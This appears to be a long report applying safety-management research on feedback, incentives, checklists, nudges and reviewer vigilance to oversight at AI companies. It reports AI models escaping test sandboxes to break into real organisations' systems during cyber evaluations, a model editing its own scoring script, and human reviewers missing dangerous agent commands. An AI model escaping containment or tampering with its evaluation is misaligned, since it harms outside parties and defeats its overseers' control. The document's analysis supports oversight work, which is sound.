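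Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, trials that repeated the feedback had smaller effects. But the bakery workers' performance declined as soon as feedback ended. The trial result is a weak reason for giving feedback only once, because trials were not randomly assigned to repeat it, and hospitals may repeat feedback mainly where a problem is stubborn.

Feedback can also do harm. According to a summary by CEBMa, a centre that promotes evidence-based management, Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis of 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. But the effects varied widely, and feedback made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons.

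The effect of feedback seems to depend partly on whether it is favourable. Patient Safety Learning's *Performance feedback* (2025) summarises a review of 173 studies by Heine and colleagues, who found that positive feedback consistently improved performance, while negative feedback helped only under particular conditions, such as a good relationship with the supervisor. According to Macquarie University's *Your annual review isn't helping* (2026), the same work casts doubt on the foundations of the annual performance review. A release manager who approved a launch too quickly is more likely to change her next decision if a colleague goes through it with her the following week, starting with what she checked well, than if she only hears about it in an annual review.

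### Texas City and the accidents that checklists miss

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. Operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the wrong level and a high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid escaped through the relief system into an old vent stack that opened straight into the air. It formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

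The refinery had been doing well on personal injury rates, the measure that BP's managers watched most closely. In 2007 an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported on BP's five American refineries. It concluded that the company had treated improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was in order. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents that arise from the design and condition of a system. A site can reduce falls and hand injuries for years while its alarms fail and its pipes corrode, because different people manage the two kinds of risk, with separate budgets.

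The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reached a similar conclusion in its 2007 report. It found that safety campaigns, goals and rewards at Texas City had focused on personal injuries and workers' behaviour. Staff in the refinery's behavioural observation programme recorded tens of thousands of observations in 2004, but these usually did not cover process safety or what managers did. Three people died at the site that year in separate accidents. Investigators also found that cost-cutting had left equipment in poor condition.

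Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued against such programmes in *What Are We to Make of Safe Behaviour Programs?* (2006). He argued that a worker's unsafe act is only the last in a chain of causes and often the wrong one to address. Observers also tend to miss brief, irregular moments of danger, such as an attempt to restart a process after an interruption. Some accidents involve no error by frontline staff at all. He suggested that observing managers would achieve the most. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), his book on Texas City, he traced the neglect of major hazards to how BP organised itself and paid its people.

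The evaluation team's checklist has the same weakness. The team could score 95% every week while the isolation software contained a fault that their test request did not reveal, or while the tests no longer measured anything useful about newer models. Neither problem would appear on the chart. The railway method of building a checklist from past injury reports would not help much, because those reports cannot include accidents that have not happened yet. An AI company would have to start from the design instead, listing the controls whose failure could cause serious harm, finding out who maintains each one, and writing down what those people must do and how often.

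Behavioural-safety practitioners have some good answers to Hopkins. Geller (2001), in *Behavior-based safety in industry*, presents the method as a way for employees to take control of their own safety rather than follow orders from above. *Implementing Behavior Based Safety*, a practical guide, accepts that managers often design workflows and rewards that make unsafe practice inevitable. A well-run programme includes asking workers about such obstacles and removing them. Any observable behaviour can also go on the list, including "tests the high-level alarm before start-up" as well as "wears gloves". A committee could also ask a refinery manager to adopt the item "reads the overdue maintenance report".

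Some evidence supports starting with people higher in the organisation. *Managerial support and feedback consequences on behavioral safety maintenance* describes experiments in which Zohar changed how supervisors dealt with their workers. Employees then used hearing protection more and had fewer minor injuries, and he and Luria later obtained similar results in an oil refinery and two food factories. These were everyday injuries, though, and large accidents are too rare for an ordinary trial to detect a change in their frequency. The claim that behavioural methods can improve process safety therefore rests mainly on reasoning.

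The field remains divided. Safety+Health's *Behavior-based safety*, a magazine article, reports that critics want employers to remove all hazards before looking for careless acts, while some companies value observation as one part of a larger system. It also notes that Tom Krause, the consultant behind the 73-site study, has changed his mind about the approach he once championed. The critics are right that hazards should come first. Praising Texas City's operators would not have moved the trailers or replaced the vent stack. Executives made those decisions, and their pay depended on other things.

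### When one task counts and another does not

BP's bonus scheme gave far more weight to costs than to safety, and it measured safety largely by injuries. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had explained the danger of such schemes in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When a job contains several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. This can happen even when employees are honest and hard-working, because their attention is limited and they give more of it to the tasks that are rewarded.

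Take an evaluation engineer who finishes test runs, which her company can count, and looks into odd results, which it cannot. Each extra unit of effort is worth B₁ to the company in finished runs and B₂ in odd results explained. Effort becomes more tiring the more she gives. The numbers c₁₁ and c₂₂ stand for how quickly that happens within each task, and c₁₂ for how much harder one task becomes when she does more of the other. She dislikes risk to a degree r, and luck affects the count of finished runs with variance σ². In this model, the best bonus for each unit of counted work is

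b = (B₁ − B₂ × c₁₂ / c₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (c₁₁ − c₁₂² / c₂₂))

Suppose B₁ is 10 and c₁₁, c₂₂ and rσ² are all 1. If the two tasks do not compete for her effort, c₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 5. If they do compete, with c₁₂ at 0.5, and explaining an odd result is worth 8, the best bonus falls to about 3.4. If explaining odd results is worth 20, twice as much as finishing runs, the best bonus is zero and the company should pay her a flat salary. When tasks compete, the bonus for measurable work should therefore shrink as the work that nobody can measure becomes more valuable.

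Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer can give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, then pay the first by results and the second a salary. This supports keeping safety evaluators separate from the product team and ineligible for any bonus for launching on time.

In the model, the engineer does some uncounted work without extra pay because she finds it interesting or thinks it matters. Psychologists have studied whether rewards can reduce that willingness, an effect known as the crowding out of intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments. In most of them, researchers gave people an interesting task, rewarded some of the participants and then watched what they did in their free time. Those who had expected a payment or prize tended to return to the task less, while praise made people return to it more. Cameron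 and Pierce (1994) had reviewed much of the same literature from a behaviour analyst's point of view and found harm only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when people received a tangible reward for doing a task regardless of how well they did it.

Attaching a payment to an obligation may change how people see it. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a field experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine. Late collections there roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt that they were buying extra time, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

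None of these participants was a well-paid engineer deciding whether to report a fault, so the size of any such effect in an AI company is unknown. Still, the findings suggest that paying engineers a small amount for each transcript they read is a poor idea. They might read more transcripts but with less curiosity, and stop when the payments stopped. Specific praise carries less risk and costs nothing. The same concern doesn't apply to a salary high enough to keep good evaluators in the job, because it isn't payment for any single act.

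### Paying people for having no incidents

A simpler flaw of a bonus for few incidents is that workers can earn it by reporting fewer accidents, which is easier than having fewer. The rules at the two mines show how strong the temptation to underreport can be. A Wyoming miner in one of the most dangerous jobs could at first earn 700 stamps a month for himself and another 700 if his whole crew stayed free of injury. If one member of a crew of ten reported an injury that kept him at home for a day, he lost 1,400 stamps and had to face nine colleagues who had each lost 700. Together they lost 7,700 stamps, slightly more than the price of a double-bed comforter.

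A miner at the mines who failed to report an injury lost his stamps for a month, and his crew lost their group award for that month. But a miner who reported a minor injury suffered the same loss. Unless the managers added the two penalties together, a miner who hid a minor injury lost no more stamps than one who reported it, and he lost none if nobody found out.

Fox and colleagues recognised the risk but pointed out that a worker cannot easily hide an injury that keeps him off work. Physicians had to confirm lost-time injuries, and supervisors' records and time clocks confirmed absences. State inspectors also made unannounced checks. The large fall in days lost is therefore probably mostly real. The figures for minor injuries are less reliable, because a miner who went to work with a sprained wrist would leave no record. Miners can also stay silent when there is no bonus. Government Executive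 (2019) describes research by US government scientists who found that mine employees sometimes did not tell their supervisors about hazards they saw or injuries they thought minor.

AI incidents are usually easier to hide than serious injuries, which tend to leave medical records and keep people off work. If a model edits the script that scores it during training, the researcher who noticed may be the only person who knows. A bonus for a quarter without reported misbehaviour would pay her to keep quiet, and the company's figures would improve because it knew less about its incidents. Geller, although an advocate of behavioural methods, observed in 2000 that most reward schemes in industry targeted injuries instead of practices. A company that wants to offer rewards should base them on the act of reporting or the quality of the follow-up, but it should avoid paying per report, which would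 bring in many trivial ones.

A company can check whether its engineers still report the same share of faults by planting known faults in test runs and counting how many they log. Suppose they used to report 80% of planted faults and 20 real incidents a quarter, which implies about 25 real incidents in all. After the bonus starts, they report only ten incidents. If they now report only 40% of planted faults, the best estimate is still 25 real incidents. The calculation assumes that real and planted faults are equally easy to notice and equally awkward to report, so the result is more a rough warning than a measurement.

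### Who gets promoted at an AI company

In September 2026 Reuters reported testimony that AI labs celebrate builders more than people who urge caution. Testimony cannot establish how promotion committees vote, and practice may differ considerably between companies. The pattern is still what one would expect from Holmström and Milgrom's argument, because a launch and the growth in users that follows are easier to observe than an accident that a delay prevented.

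Celebration matters here as well as money. Promotion may come once a year and depends on many things, whereas applause at a company meeting comes within days and everyone hears it. Behaviour analysts would expect such prompt and certain consequences to strongly influence what younger staff choose to work on. To check whether the testimony holds at a particular company, an analyst could count how often a year of company-wide announcements praised someone for a launch and how often for a justified hold. She could then compare promotion rates for product and safety staff with similar experience.

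Changing bonuses alone would not remove the incentive that comes from owning equity. Many people at AI companies own shares or options, so an evaluator on a flat salary may still gain when a launch raises the company's value. One launch probably makes little difference to an engineer's holding, but it could matter a great deal to a senior executive, who is also the person most able to overrule a release manager.

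No leading AI developer appears to have published a scheme that ties a stated share of pay to AI safety. The nearest public example is from Microsoft, which develops AI models, but it concerns cybersecurity. In May 2024, after a government review had criticised its handling of a serious intrusion, the company announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with security plans and milestones. It later made security part of every employee's performance review. Microsoft has not published a comparison showing what effect the policy had. Rewarding milestones also brings back the multitask problem, since leaders may finish the listed projects and neglect an unlisted weakness. Deng and colleagues found that some companies set performance targets for documentation, which are closer to daily AI work but have the same problem.

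The most promising thing to reward in a release manager is the quality of her decisions, judged on what she knew at the time. Each year, a committee from outside the product team could draw six of her decisions at random, some to launch and some to hold, and read them without knowing how they turned out. It would check whether she had all the required results, answered the objections in writing and gave reasons that matched the evidence. A well-argued decision to hold could then help her promotion as much as a successful launch. The committee would need some hours for each case and could still misjudge quality, but she would gain nothing by hiding a bad result unless she also kept it out of the case file.

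## Defaults, checklists and deliberate delays

Feedback, praise and pay all reach an engineer after she has acted. A company can also redesign the form, screen or procedure she is using when she acts. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used the term "choice architecture" for the way a person's options are arranged, including their order, their wording and what happens if she does nothing. Every release form arranges options in some way, even if nobody planned it.

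### Four devices that look alike

Suppose a release manager is about to ship a model with one required test result missing. A default, a reminder, a checklist or a forced stop might each prevent this, but they work for different reasons.

A default is the outcome a person gets by doing nothing. If a release form is preset to "hold", the model stays unreleased until someone changes the setting. Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort and partly because people read the preset option as a recommendation. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired shortly before the change. Many of the new employees also kept the low preset contribution rate, so people can stick with poorly chosen defaults too.

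A reminder, such as a message on the morning of the launch, brings a task to mind at a useful time. It helps people who would have acted but forgot. In 2009, Shojania and colleagues reviewed 28 trials of on-screen reminders to doctors and found a median improvement of about four percentage points in how often doctors gave the care the reminders were meant to prompt.

A checklist helps people avoid skipping a step in a long, familiar task. If two people go through it aloud, it also gives the more junior person a natural moment to raise a doubt. But the checklist only works if someone does each check, and a ticked box doesn't show whether they did.

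A forced stop prevents the next step until a condition is met or a set time has passed. In this example, the release software would not publish the model until the missing result was in the file, even if the manager forgot about it or lacked the motivation to add it. A stop that nobody can skip is not a nudge, because it removes the option of shipping without the result. It is an engineering control if software enforces it and a rule if a manager does. Somebody therefore needs the authority to impose it and grant exceptions, and must answer for any harm it causes.

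Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 hospital clinicians to usual practice or to an alert that almost completely blocked orders for a dangerous combination of a blood thinner and an antibiotic. Clinicians who saw the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

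A stop that lifts after a fixed time gives people a chance to reconsider. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) estimated that American laws requiring a wait before buying a handgun reduced gun homicides by about 17%. This finding carries over poorly to a model launch planned for months, because the decision isn't impulsive. A wait of a day or two could still give testers time to document a vague worry about a model, such as the sense some had that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

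### How well nudges work

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 papers on choice architecture, covering about two million people. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as setting a default, had the largest effects. If half of a company's engineers log their failed tests, an average effect would raise that share to about two-thirds.

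Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data later that year. Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of publication bias but had not corrected their main estimate for it. Maier and colleagues made the correction and estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. With an effect that size, the share of engineers logging failures would rise from 50% to about 52%.

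A hypothetical example shows how publication bias can inflate published effects so much. In a trial with 50 people in each group, half of whom would do the right thing without any intervention, the gap between groups must be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is two points, most such trials find no significant effect and go unpublished. The few that are published are those in which chance widened the gap to 20 points or more.

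Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the bias from selective publication by obtaining every trial that two American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for governments, had run. Their 2022 paper compared these 126 trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. Nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. They attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Much of the rest came from differences in the nudges, since government teams mostly reworded letters and emails and seldom changed a default.

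These results conflict less than they appear to. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero. An average across pension defaults, menu labels and tax letters is little help in predicting whether a particular default will work at a company. The government trials are a better guide to what a cheap message will achieve. A gain of 1.4 points is worthwhile when a tax office writes to a million people, but an AI company that sends eight engineers a reworded email should expect no visible change.

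Defaults look more promising, but mainly where people have no strong wish to change them. New employees had little reason to leave the pension plan, whereas a release manager with a launch date has a strong reason to switch "hold" to "launch", which takes one click. A default should have more effect on settings that people rarely think about, such as whether test software keeps a record of each run.

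The trial setting most like an AI developer's workplace was a research centre run by the University of Birmingham and Rolls-Royce, where highly trained staff moved between offices and laboratories. *Improving compliance with COVID-19 guidance* (Arroyos-Calvera, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2023) describes three attempts over 12 weeks to improve compliance with safety rules there. The researchers emailed staff to say that most colleagues believed in following particular rules, invited them to sign a pledge, and displayed safety pictures that employees had drawn. Staff answered daily questions about their own and their colleagues' compliance, and the operations director weighed the hand sanitiser used from 20 dispensers.

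Self-reported compliance rose by 0.16 standard deviations in the first week of the emails, but the gain had disappeared by the second. The pledge did not change self-reported compliance, and sanitiser use did not differ significantly between weeks with and without an intervention. Staff already rated their own compliance at about 6.2 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. With only 57 respondents and no control group, the trial could also have missed a small effect. A developer's evaluation team would also have difficulty detecting a small effect, and its members would probably also say that they comply.

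### Why a checklist worked in one study and not in another

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team pauses to go through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

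Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined more than 200,000 procedures at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a reduction in deaths of up to about 20%, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

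The earlier study had no control hospitals and started from a higher death rate, which may explain part of the difference. The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had local teams and support from the researchers, while Ontario did not require any particular training. Even with that support, teams at the eight hospitals completed all six tracked safety steps in only 57% of operations, up from 34%.

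Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, thought the most likely explanation for the result was that teams were not really using the checklist. Nobody observed those operating rooms for the study, but a 2012 study at an American children's hospital found a large gap between recorded and actual use. The hospital's records showed full compliance with the checks before the first cut, but when Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations, no team completed all 13 checks, and teams completed four on average.

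A Norwegian trial supports the view that the checklist can work when teams use it. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

An evaluation engineer can tick "transcripts reviewed" without reading any, just as a nurse can tick "antibiotic given" without giving it. An AI company can make this harder by asking engineers for details they could get only by doing the check, such as a transcript's number and a sentence on what was odd about it. Managers would also have to watch some of the checks, because a compliance rate of 98% may only measure how often people tick the box.

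### Warnings in the browser and a gate before release

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried nudges on people who use AI systems. *Safety Nudges* describes a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second model, normally from a different company. The second model checks for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. A small label under the reply shows how many problems it found, and users can click for an explanation or carry on.

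Forty-five people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day completed the two-week study. The extension recorded its warnings without showing them in the first week, then displayed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that it had made them more aware of possible harms. But they asked for sources, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after only 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

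The warnings may also have discouraged checking. Participants reported less checking of every kind during the week with warnings, although only the fall in seeking other viewpoints was statistically significant. One said that the tool made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That is risky because, in a test on 100 conversations, the tool was right about whether there was any problem only 75% of the time.

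Elangovan and colleagues had no control group, and every participant went through the two weeks in the same order. They also paid people to rate the warnings, so ordinary users would probably give them less attention. The study still gives a deployer good reason to distrust surveys. A hospital that added such labels to drafted messages should count how many planted errors its nurses catch, because nurses who feel more alert may not catch more errors.

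*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes SAGE-X, a set of four gates for developers. Before training, a team would forecast the risks and an independent board would approve the values the model should serve. Before release, an automatic tripwire would halt deployment if the model broke any critical safety condition. After release, monitoring would continue, with a procedure for withdrawing the model quickly.

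The tripwire has two possible results, pass and fail, and good results on other tests cannot make up for a failure. Suppose a model scores 98, 97, 96 and 95 on four tests and 20 on a fifth, which measures whether it withholds help with biological weapons. Its average is just over 81, so it would pass a rule requiring an average of 80 but fail a tripwire on the fifth test.

A gate that engineers cannot override is a forced stop, although Amin and colleagues call this a choice architecture. They support their diagnosis with a review of 130 studies, including evidence that developers bypass voluntary rules when a deadline is close. SAGE-X is an untested proposal, so nobody knows whether a company would keep to it. Staff would still have to decide beforehand which conditions count as critical and where to set the pass mark, and commercial pressure could influence those decisions instead. A tripwire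 would also miss problems that nobody had thought to measure.

### A connection that two companies believed was closed

Developers test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by giving it an exercise, usually finding a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had reached the internet during such exercises and entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that the machines were connected.

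After OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the incidents. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

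Other developers had the same problem. CTV News reported that one of Meta's models exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI as a third company whose models broke into outside organisations during testing with Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* adds that Irregular's website names Google as a customer, but this is not evidence that a Google model did the same.

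Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the disclosures as one underlying issue rather than materially separate incidents. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, replied that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Both descriptions matter for prevention, because one setting at the contractor could have protected several developers, and each developer could also have tested the connection itself.

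The table applies the four devices to this case, with checklists and stops each divided in two. The judgements are inferences from the companies' own accounts.

| Device | What it would have looked like | Would it have caught the open connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Test machines have no internet access unless someone adds it | It would probably have prevented the problem |
| Reminder | A message before testing: "Check that the network is isolated" | Probably not, as both companies believed it was |
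| Checklist item that staff answer from memory | "Internet access off?" | No |
| Checklist item that requires a test | Staff try to reach an outside address and attach the result | Yes, if they tested the machine in use |
| Forced stop before a run | Software tries the connection and blocks the run if it succeeds | Yes, for every route it tests |
| Forced stop during a run | A monitor ends the run when the model reaches the internet | Yes, but only after the connection has been made |

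Unlike at the children's hospital, ticking the box honestly would not have helped here, because staff at either company could have answered "yes, isolated" in good faith. Irregular's engineers do normally check that the name of a fictional target company does not belong to a real one, but their initial review missed a little-known real domain with the same name, and some models took that domain for part of the exercise. A name can also come into use between the design of a test and its run, so Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run.

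A person could not do all of these checks by hand. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations for a release and has 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. If a manual connection test took two minutes, 3,000 tests would take 100 hours. Staff could instead test each configuration once, but the settings often vary between experiments. Software can repeat the test on every run, so the forced stop is the best choice for this fault.

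Reading transcripts afterwards is a much weaker safeguard than a connection test. The three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed involved only six runs, so reviewers who read a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A connection test checks for the fault itself, which was presumably present in many runs where the model never used it.

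Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, environment configuration. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the second may be false. In its own evaluations, an automatic classifier blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

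These measures have limits. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, so companies need a way to grant exceptions, and a busy company may grant them too easily. The environment in the Hugging Face incident would have passed a connection test because it had no open connection, but OpenAI's models broke out of it. In Anthropic's incidents, the models' conduct was also at fault. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, but after further study it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

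Anthropic had already tried a deliberate delay elsewhere. In April 2026 it began a pause of roughly a month on all changes to its training environments, where its models practise tasks. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and returned those to use only after fixing them. But Anthropic also reports that in some cases human reviewers dismissed an automatic warning as a false alarm and left a faulty environment in use. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. A separate company-wide security effort, which also began in April, did not cover evaluations by outside contractors, where the connection was still open.

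## Keeping human reviewers of AI systems attentive

Many deployers rely on people in a similar position to the reviewers who dismissed Anthropic's warnings. These people approve or reject what an AI system proposes, such as a reply to a patient or a command on a company's server. Nearly all the proposals are fine, so the few harmful ones are easy to miss.

Psychologists have found three separate reasons why people miss things they are checking for. Attention fades during a long watch, people overlook rare things more often than common ones, and a machine's suggestions sway their judgement. The classic evidence for the first two comes from simulated radar displays and baggage searches. Researchers have studied the third partly with AI systems, especially in medicine.

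### Why careful people miss errors

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews and similar teams, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. Across many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

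Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes three possibilities: observers become worse at telling a signal from its background, demand more evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while. Counting false alarms can help a deployer distinguish between these. If a reviewer objects to fewer harmless actions as well as fewer harmful ones, she has probably become reluctant to object or stopped reading, and may still be able to recognise a bad action when she looks at it.

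The second cause, the prevalence effect, depends on how common errors are and can occur even in a short shift. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in artificial baggage images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people learn to expect nothing and give up each search sooner. A break would not change that expectation, because targets would be just as rare afterwards.

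Automation bias arises only when a machine has already given an answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

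The rarity of errors cannot explain this result, since three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong. But the experimenters invented the suggestions, and a commercial product would presumably make fewer mistakes, so the figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists go wrong in practice. If errors were rarer, the prevalence effect would add to the automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that having the AI explain its suggestions does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

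### How people respond to requests from AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as running commands on a computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. However, a plan also gives users more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

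The number of people who switch the requests off is stronger evidence of approval fatigue. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A behaviour analyst would expect this, because clicking "approve" ends an interruption at once and almost never leads to anything bad, which reinforces the habit of approving.

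As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to approve its actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users automatically approved every Claude Code action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

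That may be true of many users, but the data cannot show whether they step in when it matters. They most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, which may have nothing to do with safety. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so that those who remain are more trusting. On Anthropic's programming interface for other companies, 87% of the agent's actions in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with only 67% in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

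To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so combining their refusals with the classifier's blocks would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

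Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness cannot be the main cause of the misses, because testers missed five in six even at the start. The drop looks like declining vigilance, but the early and late figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who click fastest may be overrepresented among the people who reached 50 requests.

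The testers were not risking their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also used the study to justify making the classifier the default, and did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same test. Even so, a result this low from more than a thousand people is hard to dismiss. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

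Reviewers can do much better when they know the subject and have time. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented findings in 6.5% of a model's responses. Doctors who reviewed the model's output caught most of them, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it may leave out inventions they did not notice. A cardiologist studying one difficult case also has far more reason to check than a programmer who has already handled dozens of requests that afternoon.

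Results this good depend on the quality of the model's suggestions. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's help, but that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Evidence from everyday work is even scarcer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

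### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport security has the same difficulty as the hospital or the software company, since hardly any passenger carries a bomb. Many airports therefore use software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether she found it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these inserted threats. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before she resumes work.

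Planting targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection of the kind the experimenters planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%.

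Planted displays helped even without feedback, so most of the benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because a person who misses a planted target may otherwise never know it was there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also increased false alarms.

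The benefit of inserting test cases may be smaller for trained professionals, or no greater than that of a second opinion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. A good score on planted images also doesn't guarantee good security. In a 2015 undercover exercise at American airports, agents got about 95% of their mock weapons and explosives past security. The exercise tested body searches as well as X-rays, so its result is not directly comparable with the 88%, but the gap is a reason to test with physical objects too.

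### Sixty planted errors among 10,000 actions

In a hypothetical example, a deployer's AI agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, ten of them harmful. One reviewer catches 40% of harmful actions and another catches 80%. Both mistakenly stop 1% of safe actions. The table shows what a manager could expect if each reviewer checked a month's actions and the deployer added 60 planted errors.

| | Reviewer who catches 40% | Reviewer who catches 80% |
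|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 4 | 8 |
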